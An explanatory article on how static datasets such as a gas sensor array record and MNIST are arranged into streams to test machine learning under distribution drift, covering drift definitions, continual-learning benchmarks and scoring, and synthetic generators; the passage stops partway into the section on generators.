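# How static datasets are turned into streams for testing machine learning under distribution drift

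## What is distribution drift, and why are its dates usually unknown?

Distribution drift is a change over time in the statistical distribution of the data that a machine learning model receives. Engineers usually train a model on a static dataset, a fixed collection of examples gathered once, and then apply it to data that keep arriving. If prices, habits, weather or measuring instruments change in the meantime, the model's predictions can get worse. To study this problem, researchers need test data whose distribution changes, and they often make it by arranging the examples of a static dataset into a stream, a sequence that the model receives in a set order. Much of what a test score means depends on how they choose to arrange the examples.

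Chemical sensors are a simple example of drift. A metal-oxide gas sensor changes its electrical resistance when a gas reaches its surface, and a classifier can learn to identify the gas from the pattern across several sensors. But over time the surface slowly reorganises (ageing), and gases from earlier measurements bind to it, sometimes permanently (poisoning) (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021, *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*). As a result, the same gas under the same conditions produces a different signal.

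The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) holds 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken over 36 months with an array of 16 gas sensors. The dataset groups the months into ten batches. Classifiers trained and tested within a single batch identify the gas with about 99% to 100% accuracy under cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) reports much lower accuracy on later batches. An ensemble of support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, was trained on the first two batches and scored 87.8% on batch 3 and 39.7% on batch 10.

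Ageing may not explain the whole loss. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on this dataset in two ways. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 in cross-validation with all the months mixed together, but 0.56 when they trained it on the first five batches and tested it on the last five. They attribute the gap to the mixing, which lets a classifier train on readings from the same period as its test readings.

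Sensor aging is surely a large part of it, but the mix of gases also changed. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) lists how often each gas occurs in each batch. Toluene accounts for 79 of the 3,633 measurements in the first five batches, about 2%, and for none in batches 3 to 5. In the last five batches it accounts for 17%. A classifier trained on so little toluene would do badly on the later batches even if the sensors had not aged. The choice of training months matters too. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) used nine batches for training and the remaining one for testing, with one gas left out each time, and accuracy on the remaining gases fell only to between 0.85 and 0.89. Most of the test batches in that design have training batches both before and after them.

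### What can change, and how fast

Write $X$ for the input (here 128 numbers computed from the sensors' responses) and $Y$ for the label (the gas). The example at position $t$ of a stream comes from a probability distribution $P_t(X,Y)$, and drift between positions $t$ and $u$ means that $P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y)$. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y)\,P_t(X \mid Y).$$

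A change in $P(X)$ is virtual drift, which happens, for instance, when technicians start to test stronger concentrations. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is real drift. For example, ageing has moved ethanol's readings to where acetone's used to be, so the same readings now indicate a different gas. Real drift can also be artificial, as when a programmer swaps two labels in a file. A change in $P(Y)$ is a change in the class proportions, as with toluene.

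Definitions of virtual drift vary. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any change in $P(X)$. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) uses it only when new inputs appear and the correct answers for all the old inputs stay the same.

The categories also overlap, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a sensor has only two readings, high and low. Gas A gives a high reading 80% of the time and gas B 40% of the time, and the sensor never ages. At first the two gases are equally common. A high reading then comes from A with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.67$, so the best rule is to name A on a high reading and B on a low one. Now suppose only the proportions of the two gases change.

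| Share of gas A | P(A given high) | P(A given low) | Accuracy of the original rule | Best rule now | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.70 | A if high, B if low | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.64 | always B | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | always A | 0.80 |

When A's share drops to 20%, the correct prediction for a high reading changes from A to B, even though each gas still produces the same readings as before. $P(X \mid Y)$ is unchanged, but $P(Y)$, $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ have all changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) notes that this happens readily when classes overlap heavily.

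Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Cerqueira and colleagues give each drift a start $d_s$ (the drift point), an end $d_e$ and a width $w = d_e - d_s$.

- In an abrupt drift the width is zero: someone replaces the sensor array overnight.
- In a gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist for a while and the new one becomes steadily more frequent, as when a plant swaps out its sensors one at a time.
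- An incremental drift passes through intermediate states. Ageing is the obvious example.
- In a recurring drift an earlier distribution comes back, as with weekends or seasons.

A single faulty reading is not drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) discusses an extra condition that explicitly excludes such cases by requiring a new distribution to last for at least two time points before it counts as drift.

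### Why a timestamp does not date a drift

Even if every gas reading had an exact date, the dates would not establish when the distribution changed, because nobody observes a distribution directly. There is at most one reading at any instant, and one reading is compatible with almost any $P_t(X,Y)$. For this reason, *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) often uses the distribution over an interval, $P_{[t,u]}(X,Y)$, which an analyst can estimate from all the examples in that interval. The analyst has to choose the length of this interval, or window.

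That choice determines which changes are visible. Suppose gases A and B again have equal shares, except during a spell of 50 readings in which A's share is 20%. Over a window of 1,000 readings that includes the spell, A's expected share is 48.5%. Chance alone typically moves the share in a sample of that size by about 1.6 percentage points, so the spell can't be detected. A window of exactly those 50 readings would contain about 10 readings of A, rather than the 25 that equal shares would give, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. In a window of five readings, chance could again explain the difference. Souza and colleagues note more generally that a long window can hide short-lived distributions, and a very short one may hold too few examples to recognise any.

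Whether drift is visible in a sample also depends on how often observations are made. A thermometer read once a day at noon doesn't reveal the daily cycle that an hourly record shows. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) therefore treats drift as a property of the process that generates the data, not of any one sample. Its definition adds a distribution $P_T$ over observation times. A process has drift if there is a positive probability that the data distributions differ at two times drawn at random from $P_T$. Equivalently, the process has drift if the data and the time are statistically dependent.

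This second form is directly relevant to constructed streams. Thoroughly shuffling a dataset removes any dependence between its examples and their position, even if the world changed while people were collecting it, and sorting the examples by one of their properties creates that dependence even if the world stayed the same.

Gaps in a record make dating drift even harder. Souza and colleagues describe a trap with an optical sensor that measures how mosquitoes fly. One species, *Culex quinquefasciatus*, is inactive from dawn to dusk, so the trap records nothing while conditions change during the day. The insects' flight changes with those conditions, and the evening's first readings look like an abrupt drift. Timestamps would show the gap but not what happened during it. The gas record also has gaps, jumping from month 24 to month 30 and then to month 36.

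When the date of a drift is unknown, people commonly look for a drop in accuracy. Souza and colleagues object that a classifier can also lose accuracy because it generalised poorly from the start or because noisy data arrived. Drift can also occur without a drop in accuracy. In the table above, when A's share rises from 50% to 80%, the original rule becomes wrong for every low reading, yet its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.76, so an alarm triggered by rising errors would miss the change. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague", since it depends heavily on the type of model and the exact set-up. Monitoring the inputs instead does not always work. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ does not, only labels can reveal the drift, and those labels may arrive late.

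Even precise timestamps cannot separate sensor drift from another change that happened at the same time. Dennler and colleagues examined a different gas dataset, recorded in a wind tunnel, in which the file names contained the time of every trial. The times showed that the ten gases had been recorded in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors' resting signal drifted over those weeks, so it was a clue to the date and hence to the gas. A simple classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each trial, 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. Fonollosa and colleagues report that the gases in the 36-month dataset were injected in random order, which is the right precaution, although the toluene counts show that the mix of gases still changed from batch to batch.

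Cerqueira and colleagues describe drift points in real-world data as "typically unknown", so they inject their own changes at positions they control.

### The choices behind a constructed stream

Turning a static dataset into a stream involves six choices. The table lists them for the gas data and for a very common stream made from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

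| Choice | Digits, split by class | Gas readings, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Images of the digits 0 to 9 | 13,910 measurements of six gases |
| Ordering | 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9 | By month |
| Task boundaries | After each pair of digits | After each batch |
| Transformation | None here; other versions permute the pixels or rotate the images | None beyond the summary of each sensor response |
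| What the learner is told | In some versions, which pair an image belongs to | In some versions, the correct labels of each new batch |
| Scoring | Accuracy on all digits so far | Accuracy on later batches |

A task is one of the successive blocks into which the builder cuts the stream, and a task boundary is where two blocks meet. Task boundaries are easily confused with drift points. The two coincide in the digit stream because the builder changes the classes exactly at each cut, but they need not coincide in the gas data. According to Fonollosa and colleagues, the makers formed the gas batches so that each would contain enough measurements, as evenly spread as possible. Batch 2 pools months 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, so any sensor aging over those months falls within a single task. The month of each measurement is known, but nobody recorded the drift point, if there is a single one. Moving the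 task boundaries can change the results even when the data stay the same.

The ordering need not be chronological either. Souza and colleagues distinguish sequences in time from sequences in space, such as successive sections of a road surface, and from logical sequences that follow neither. They also class some popular "streams" as unordered, and these contain no drift. They write that the gas data was not meant as a stream and that its batches do not follow the order of sampling. However, the months that Fonollosa and colleagues list run in sequence from batch to batch, so the batches are in chronological order, but the published files give no dates for the individual readings within a batch.

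The difficulty of a test can depend on what the learner is told about the tasks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare two ways of testing on the split digits. A model told that an image comes from the last task only has to choose between 8 and 9, but without that information it must choose among all ten digits. They also note that if each task contained only one class, knowing the task would reveal the class. Some methods also need to know where the task boundaries are during training. For example, elastic weight consolidation protects the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and it computes their importance before the model moves to a new task. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, object that task boundaries are usually unavailable in real use.

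### Two research traditions and their scores

Two research communities build such streams, with different goals. Data stream mining, which Cossu and colleagues call streaming machine learning, deals with data that arrive too fast and in too large a volume to store. Its methods process each example once, use little memory, and must be able to predict at any time. They are designed to be accurate on current data and freely discard old knowledge. Continual learning began with the observation that neural networks lose earlier abilities when they are trained on new data. Its methods usually train on a large block of data for as long as needed before moving to the next, and are designed to retain what they learned earlier.

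According to *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues, 2026), continual learning assumes an abrupt drift at every new task, while stream mining tries to detect when drifts occur.

Stream miners score a model by test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation. The model receives $X_t$ and predicts a label. The true label $Y_t$ then arrives, the evaluator marks the prediction right or wrong, and the model updates on the pair before the next input comes. Because each example is used for testing before training, the evaluation needs no separate test set. The running share of correct predictions is the online accuracy. It can lag badly if it covers the whole past. For example, a model that gets 900 of its first 1,000 predictions right and then, after a drift, only 50 of the next 100 still has an online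 accuracy of 86%. The basic procedure also ignores label delay, since it assumes that every label arrives before the next input.

Continual learning relies on held-out test sets, one for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on all the tasks each time it finishes one, and collect the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With three tasks and invented numbers:

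| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, $(0.62 + 0.78 + 0.94)/3 = 0.78$. To measure forgetting, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare the last row with the diagonal, which holds the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it:

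$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right) = \frac{(0.62-0.80)+(0.78-0.90)}{2} = -0.15.$$

BWT stands for backward transfer, and a negative value means the model has forgotten, here by an average of 0.15. Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure the drop from the model's best accuracy on a task before the latest round of training. Task 1 peaked at 0.86 after the second round, so its drop is 0.24 instead of 0.18. Task 2 still drops by 0.12, so average forgetting is 0.18.

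Even "accuracy" has more than one definition. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which tests models on photographs from successive periods, averages every entry on and below the diagonal, which would give 0.82 for the same matrix. The entries just above the diagonal, 0.30 and 0.40, are closest to test-then-train evaluation because each is the model's accuracy on the task it will learn next.

Under real drift, the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. In the example of the sensor with two readings, if A's share falls permanently from 50% to 20%, a model that adapts perfectly switches from the original rule to always naming B. Its accuracy on new readings rises to 0.80, but its accuracy on the test set from the first period drops from 0.70 to 0.50, which counts as forgetting of 0.20. Giannini and colleagues criticise continual learning for scoring models on old test sets that are no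 longer relevant. They would measure adaptation by test-then-train evaluation and keep separate test sets only for selected concepts, so someone would still have to decide which parts of the past matter.

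## What do permuted, rotated and class-split datasets test?

Many continual-learning experiments use toy streams, sequences made by transforming the inputs of a small standard dataset or dividing its classes. The dataset is very often MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The builder of the stream decides in advance that all parts of the past matter, usually equally.

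### How builders make the streams

The current designs go back to 2013, when Srivastava, Masci and colleagues split MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9 in *Compete to Compute*. They trained a network on the low digits, stored its output layer, attached a new one and trained on the high digits. Then they put the stored layer back and tested the network on the low digits again. Its error on those digits had risen from 1.4% to 57.8% with sigmoid units, an older kind of artificial neuron, from 1.3% to 16.6% with the newer rectified linear units, and from 1.6% to 6.1% with the competing units they proposed.

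Permuted MNIST comes from Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. The recipe is short:

1. Draw a random reordering of the 784 pixel positions.
2. Rearrange every image, in the training and test sets alike, by this one reordering. Leave the labels alone.
3. Train the model on the result.
4. Draw a new reordering for the next task.

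Goodfellow and colleagues used two tasks, but later experiments commonly use ten, often starting with ordinary MNIST. A permuted digit looks like random noise to a person, but a fully connected network learns it about as easily as the original because nothing in the network's design depends on which pixels are neighbours.

Some later papers, including *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018), credit Permuted MNIST to Srivastava and colleagues. The confusion may come from their experiment on "permutation invariant" MNIST, a term that only means the network does not use the image's two-dimensional layout.

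Rotated MNIST rotates all the images in a task by the same angle. In *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues trace it to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato in 2017 and consider it more practical and meaningful than the permuted version. Neighbouring tasks can be very similar. A replication study, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), used ten tasks, each rotated 10 degrees further than the last.

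Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced the usual form of Split MNIST, with five tasks of two consecutive digits, in *Improved multitask learning through synaptic intelligence*. They gave the network a separate output layer, or head, for each pair and computed the training loss only over the two digits in the current task. They did this to avoid "crosstalk" between tasks. If a network has a single output layer for all ten digits, training it only on 8 and 9 also trains it not to predict the other eight.

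Split CIFAR-100 applies the same idea to CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. It divides the classes into equal groups and presents one group at a time. Sodhani and colleagues list versions with two, five, ten and twenty groups, the earliest from 2017, so the name alone does not identify a specific test. The 2018 paper on hard attention combined groups of 2 classes from CIFAR-10 with groups of 20 from CIFAR-100, so that each task had a similar number of training images.

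Other streams present whole datasets one after another. Sodhani and colleagues describe 5-datasets, which consists of CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), notMNIST (letters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with ten classes each. They also describe MNIST Fellowship, which joins MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters. A stream can also use a single dataset and corrupt its images differently in each task, for instance with noise, then blur, then fog.

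### Which part of the distribution changes

These constructions change different parts of $P(X,Y)$:

| Stream | Changes at a task boundary | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted or Rotated MNIST | $P(X)$ | $P(Y)$ |
| One dataset under successive corruptions | $P(X)$ | $P(Y)$ |
| Split MNIST or CIFAR-100 with the original labels | $P(Y)$, and therefore $P(X)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ |
| Split MNIST, labelled "first" or "second" of the pair | $P(X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ |
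| Different datasets with different classes | $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ | The right label for each old image |
| Any of these datasets with its labels permuted | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ |

In every row but the last, an old image keeps its old label, so one model could in principle solve all the tasks at once. This is virtual drift, even by the narrow definition that requires all the old answers to stay correct. It also means that forgetting is always a fault in these streams. In the earlier example of the two-reading gas sensor, a model had to give up its old rule to stay accurate, but no digit classifier needs to unlearn what a 3 looks like. (Rotation has an exception. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and a stream that went that far would contain some real drift.)

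Permuting the labels creates real drift, because the same picture gets a different correct answer in the next task. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) uses label-permuted streams made from CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, alongside MNIST with permuted inputs. Testing a model on old tasks from a label-permuted stream makes little sense unless the model is told which labelling applies.

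### What the model knows at test time

Hsu and colleagues used Split MNIST to compare three common ways of testing a model after it has trained on all the tasks.

- In task-incremental testing, each test image comes with its task number, as in the easier of Chaudhry and colleagues' two tests.
- In domain-incremental testing there is no task number, but the possible answers are the same in every task. The model says whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair. As the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, this amounts to telling even digits from odd ones.
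- Class-incremental testing is their harder test, with no task number and all ten digits to choose from.

Suppose a model has been trained on all five tasks but can now only tell 8 from 9. When it must choose among ten digits, it gets the last pair right and everything else wrong, so its average over the five tasks is $(0+0+0+0+1)/5 = 20\%$. If it is given the task number, it can guess between two digits on each old task and be right half the time, which raises the average to $(4 \times 0.5 + 1)/5 = 60\%$, even though it has forgotten just as much. Guessing on the old tasks in the domain-incremental test also gives 60%.

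Hsu and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units and averaged each result over ten runs. The first row below is the calculation above, and the others are some of their average accuracies, in percent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the last pair, guesses otherwise | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
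| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence (Zenke and colleagues' method) | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Equal penalty on changing any weight | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| Rehearsal with about 1,100 stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

The second row, ordinary training with no protection against forgetting, shows how much the testing rule matters. In the class-incremental test, the model does as badly as one that knows only 8 and 9, but it reaches 93.5% when given the task number. If its accuracy on the last pair was about 99%, it averaged about 92% on the four older pairs, so it had kept most of its ability to tell apart the digits within a pair, such as 0 and 1.

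On the same assumption, the domain-incremental score implies that the model averaged about 44% on the older pairs, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because rules it learned on 8 and 9 mislead it on earlier digits. For example, many 4s look like 9s, so the model may label them as the second digit of their pair when 4 is the first.

Hsu and colleagues mainly objected that researchers had compared new methods with weak baselines under inconsistent rules. Synaptic intelligence, like elastic weight consolidation, protects weights according to their estimated importance. A penalty that treats every weight alike did about as well. So did ordinary training with Adagrad, an optimiser that makes smaller updates to weights it has already changed a lot. It scored 98.1% when the model was given the task number. Storing a few old images and mixing them into later training did far better than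 all of these methods in the two harder tests, and the images took up no more memory than the importance estimates.

### The objections to permuted pixels and separate heads

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, set out five conditions for a convincing test. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confusion, all tasks should share one output layer, the model should not get the task number at test time, it should not retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. They illustrate the conditions with a Mars rover that drives onto new terrain, which may look misleadingly like the old. Permuted MNIST amounts to randomly rewiring the rover's sensors, which would not happen on such a drive.

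Their experiments concentrated on methods that penalise changes to important weights. These minimise a loss of roughly the form

$$\tilde{L} = L_{\text{new}} + c \sum_k \Omega_k \left(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the current task, $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, $\Omega_k$ is its estimated importance and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. On Split MNIST with one shared output layer, elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning, a related method that keeps a probability distribution over the weights, both forgot the old digits completely. Generative replay, which trains extra networks to produce imitation images of old digits and mixes these into later training, reached about 96%. With separate heads, all the methods did well.

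Separate heads change both training and testing, so Farquhar and Gal also tried changing only the test. They trained the model with one shared output layer as before, then blocked every answer outside the correct pair of classes during testing. All the methods succeeded again, so most of the apparent success came from the task number. As they point out, anyone who had the task number in practice could simply train a separate classifier for each task.

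Their case against Permuted MNIST is harder to assess. They trained a model on one task and measured its uncertainty early in training on the next, using the entropy of its predictions (0 means complete confidence). The entropy was 0.003 when the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the next was 5 to 9, and 0.453 when the next task was a permutation of the same digits. Giving all ten digits equal probability would produce an entropy of 2.3 or 3.3, depending on the unit, so the model was still fairly confident about the permuted images, though much less than about the digits 5 to 9.

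Farquhar and Gal argue that confident mistakes produce gradients large enough to overwhelm the penalty on changing old weights. For a single image, the gradient at output $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 otherwise, so a confident error makes it large. They measured the gradients in 100 training runs of each kind and found much larger ones on the split digits.

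The split test also changes the classes, unlike the permuted test. For a single image, a confident mistake produces only slightly larger gradients than an uncertain guess. If a model gives an image of a 7 a 100% probability of being a 1, the absolute values of the gradients at its outputs add up to 2. If it gives every digit 10%, they add up to 1.8. The bigger difference probably appears when the gradients are averaged over a batch of images. In the split test, every image pushes the outputs for 0 to 4 down, and together the images push those for 5 to 9 up. With permuted images, all ten digits keep occurring, so many of the pushes cancel out. The consistent push in the split test is the crosstalk that Zenke and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it could occur even if the new digits looked nothing like the old ones. Farquhar and Gal also tried multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 on the split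 digits, which did not significantly help. They concluded that the penalty's gradient was wrong in direction as well as size.

Hsu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running permuted and split streams under the same three testing rules, and their results support the conclusion. Their baselines generally did as well or better on the permuted streams, even though these had more tasks and more classes.

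### GDumb

If a stream tests continual learning, a method that does not learn continually should do badly on it. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tested such a method. During the stream, GDumb only stores examples, in a memory that holds up to $k$ of them and is designed to give each class an equal share. When the memory is full, a new example from an under-represented class replaces a random example from the largest class. At test time, GDumb trains a network from scratch on the stored examples alone. If the test supplies a task number, GDumb chooses only among the classes in that task.

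With a memory of $k = 500$ images, GDumb scored 91.9% in the class-incremental test on Split MNIST, against 87.9% for the best competing method. On Split CIFAR-10 with the same memory, it scored 45.8% against 35.5%. The supplement, *A Surprisingly Effective Approach for Continual Learning*, lists 1,000 training images per task for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. GDumb's memory therefore held a tenth of the MNIST stream and a hundredth of the CIFAR-10 stream.

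GDumb did worse than two established methods, iCaRL and BiC, on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images. Its accuracy averaged 45.2% over the course of the stream, compared with 58.8% for iCaRL and 63.8% for BiC. GDumb did better than both when the stream began with 50 classes and then added one at a time, with a memory that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 images. It averaged 58.4%, compared with 44.2% for iCaRL and 47.1% for BiC. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods like BiC, which correct a bias towards recent classes, do well with a few large tasks but deteriorate over many small ones. One version of PODNet, a method designed for many small tasks, still beat GDumb in the one-class-at-a-time test, with 61.4%.

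GDumb's success is strong evidence that final accuracy on these streams can depend more on what a method stores than on how it updates. It is weaker evidence about methods that must be ready to predict at any time. In one of the CIFAR tests, GDumb trained in about a minute on an ordinary graphics card, less time than the competing methods needed for the whole stream. But test-then-train evaluation requires a prediction for every example before the method trains on it. If GDumb retrained before each prediction, a stream of 50,000 images would take about five weeks.

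In 2024, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues replaced learned features with a fixed random transformation of the raw pixels, chosen before the model saw any data, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The random features were better than those deep networks learned from the stream.

### Blurry boundaries

In the streams so far, each class occurs in only one task. A blurry stream lets tasks share classes. In a blurry Split MNIST, for example, 90% of the images in each task might come from its own pair of digits and 10% from the other eight. $P(Y)$ still changes at each boundary, but by less, and earlier digits reappear in later tasks, so every method gets some rehearsal without having to store old images. If every task draws evenly from all ten digits, there is no drift.

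GDumb needs no task boundaries, so blurring them should not hurt it much. With blurry tasks and unequal class sizes, it scored 88.9% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, which was 11 and 16 points above the best competing method. Prabhu and colleagues also note that the usual measures of forgetting assume separate tasks. When a class keeps returning, there is no single point after which a model can begin to forget it.

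*Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the overlap directly, using 50,000 artificial smell patterns in 100 classes, presented in five stages. When half the classes overlapped between stages instead of none, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 19.1% for a simple model and from 43.2% to 30.1% for the paper's own modular model. These scores average accuracy over the whole stream and count only the classes seen so far. With separate stages, the model chooses among just 20 classes in the first stage, and with overlap it soon faces more. That probably explains some of the drop, so the comparison does not measure the effect of gentler drift alone.

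### The case for toy streams

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticizes synthetic benchmarks more broadly. It argues that most of them add abrupt, artificial changes to an existing dataset that is simple enough for a large model to master. It favors environments in which a bigger model always has more to learn. But it also grants that the usual approach has advantages: the datasets already exist, there are known results to compare with, and researchers can try out ideas quickly at small scale.

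Toy streams also let an experimenter change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In real data, many things change together, as the ageing sensors and the changing mix of gases did in the gas dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues designed Permuted MNIST for this kind of controlled experiment. They compared it to learning Italian after Spanish, where the words differ but much of the underlying structure is the same, and asked whether a network would connect the rearranged pixels to the pen strokes it had already learned. It apparently did not. The weights in its first layer hardly changed, which suggests that the higher layers adapted instead. Farquhar and Gal accept that the randomly rearranged pixels suited this purpose, but they object to the later use of the same stream as a general benchmark.

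*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a two-task experiment that permuted only a central square of each image and varied the square's size. At a width of 0 pixels the two tasks are identical, and at 28 the whole image is permuted. Forgetting was worst when the square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide, covering between 33% and 73% of the image. The standard benchmark, which permutes the whole image, is therefore not the hardest version, and this fits Farquhar and Gal's view that it is too easy.

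*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) is the largest recent study of this kind. It examines how forgetting depends on feature learning, meaning how much a network's internal representations change during training. A parameter, $\gamma_0$, controls the amount of change, from very little near 0 to a great deal at 1. On Split CIFAR-10, average accuracy was highest when $\gamma_0$ was about 0.1. Below that value the network learned new tasks poorly, and well above it forgetting rose sharply.

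To test whether the best $\gamma_0$ depends on how similar the tasks are, they trained the same type of network on five permuted versions of MNIST and varied the share of pixels left in place. They kept the digits, the labels, the number of tasks and the length of training the same. When the tasks were more alike, the representations changed less, forgetting set in at a higher $\gamma_0$, and the best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. Because the experimenters set the similarity themselves, the result is good evidence that similarity caused the shift, and better evidence than a record of ageing sensors could provide.

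However, the size of the permuted area is only a rough measure of how similar two tasks are. MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, about half the area of the image. Graldi and colleagues permute the middle of the image first, so at a nominal similarity of 0.5 they have already scrambled nearly all the ink, and mostly blank border stays in place. This may also help explain why forgetting peaked at intermediate sizes in the 2024 experiment. Permuting a 20-by-20 square keeps the ink within the same set of pixels, so the network has to reuse the same input weights for the new task. Permuting the whole image moves about half the ink onto pixels that were usually blank, whose weights were hardly needed for the old task.

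Graldi and colleagues also varied similarity in a less artificial way, by changing the number of classes per task in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The best $\gamma_0$ again moved towards 1 as the tasks became more alike. But with many classes per task, high values of $\gamma_0$ *reduced* forgetting, which had not happened with the permuted digits. They think that a large first task teaches features that later tasks can reuse. Randomly permuting pixels leaves few such features to reuse, so someone who tested only on Permuted MNIST would have missed the effect. The TinyImageNet experiment is less controlled, though, because changing the number of classes also changes each task's difficulty and amount of data.

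### How researchers use them in 2025 and 2026

Permuted and Rotated MNIST are now used mostly for explanation, teaching and replication. The 2025 replication used both to compare elastic weight consolidation with simpler methods, retesting the old tasks after each new one. The percentages from 2018 and 2020 still show how much the testing rules matter, but they don't show how well current systems retain what they learn, because they come from small networks that started from random weights.

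Split CIFAR-100 is still used as a benchmark, but often with models already trained on a much larger set of images, which changes what it tests. In an abstract reproduced by Wizwand, Paul Janson and colleagues describe a baseline that never updates its pretrained network. It uses the network to turn each image into a list of numbers, averages these lists for each class, and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 88.5% without using task numbers or stored images, and beat most of the leading methods that started from the same network. The order of the examples does not affect an average, so shuffling the stream would not change this baseline's final score, and the method has practically no drift to cope with.

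In 2026, Yan and colleagues tested pretrained models on blurry streams in which the model sees each example only as it arrives. Their method beat the strongest competitor's final accuracy by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 24.6 points on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They attribute the larger gain to the finer distinctions between the bird classes.

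## How can drift be created at a known point in a stream?

A synthetic generator is a program that produces a stream, and whoever writes it can decide when the distribution changes. Experiments on detecting drift rely heavily on these generators. The best-known ones are decades old. STAGGER dates from 1986, Agrawal from 1993 and SEA from 2001, according to *Streams*, the generator list of MOA, a widely used software package for stream mining.

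### Synthetic generators

STAGGER produces objects with a size (small, medium or large), a shape (circle, square or triangle) and a colour (red, blue or green). scikit-multiflow's *STAGGERGenerator* gives three rules for labelling them. An object is positive if it is small and red under one rule, green or a circle under another, and medium or large under the third. To create a drift, the builder switches from one rule to another. Switching from "small and red" to "green or a circle" changes the labels of 16 of the 27 possible objects.

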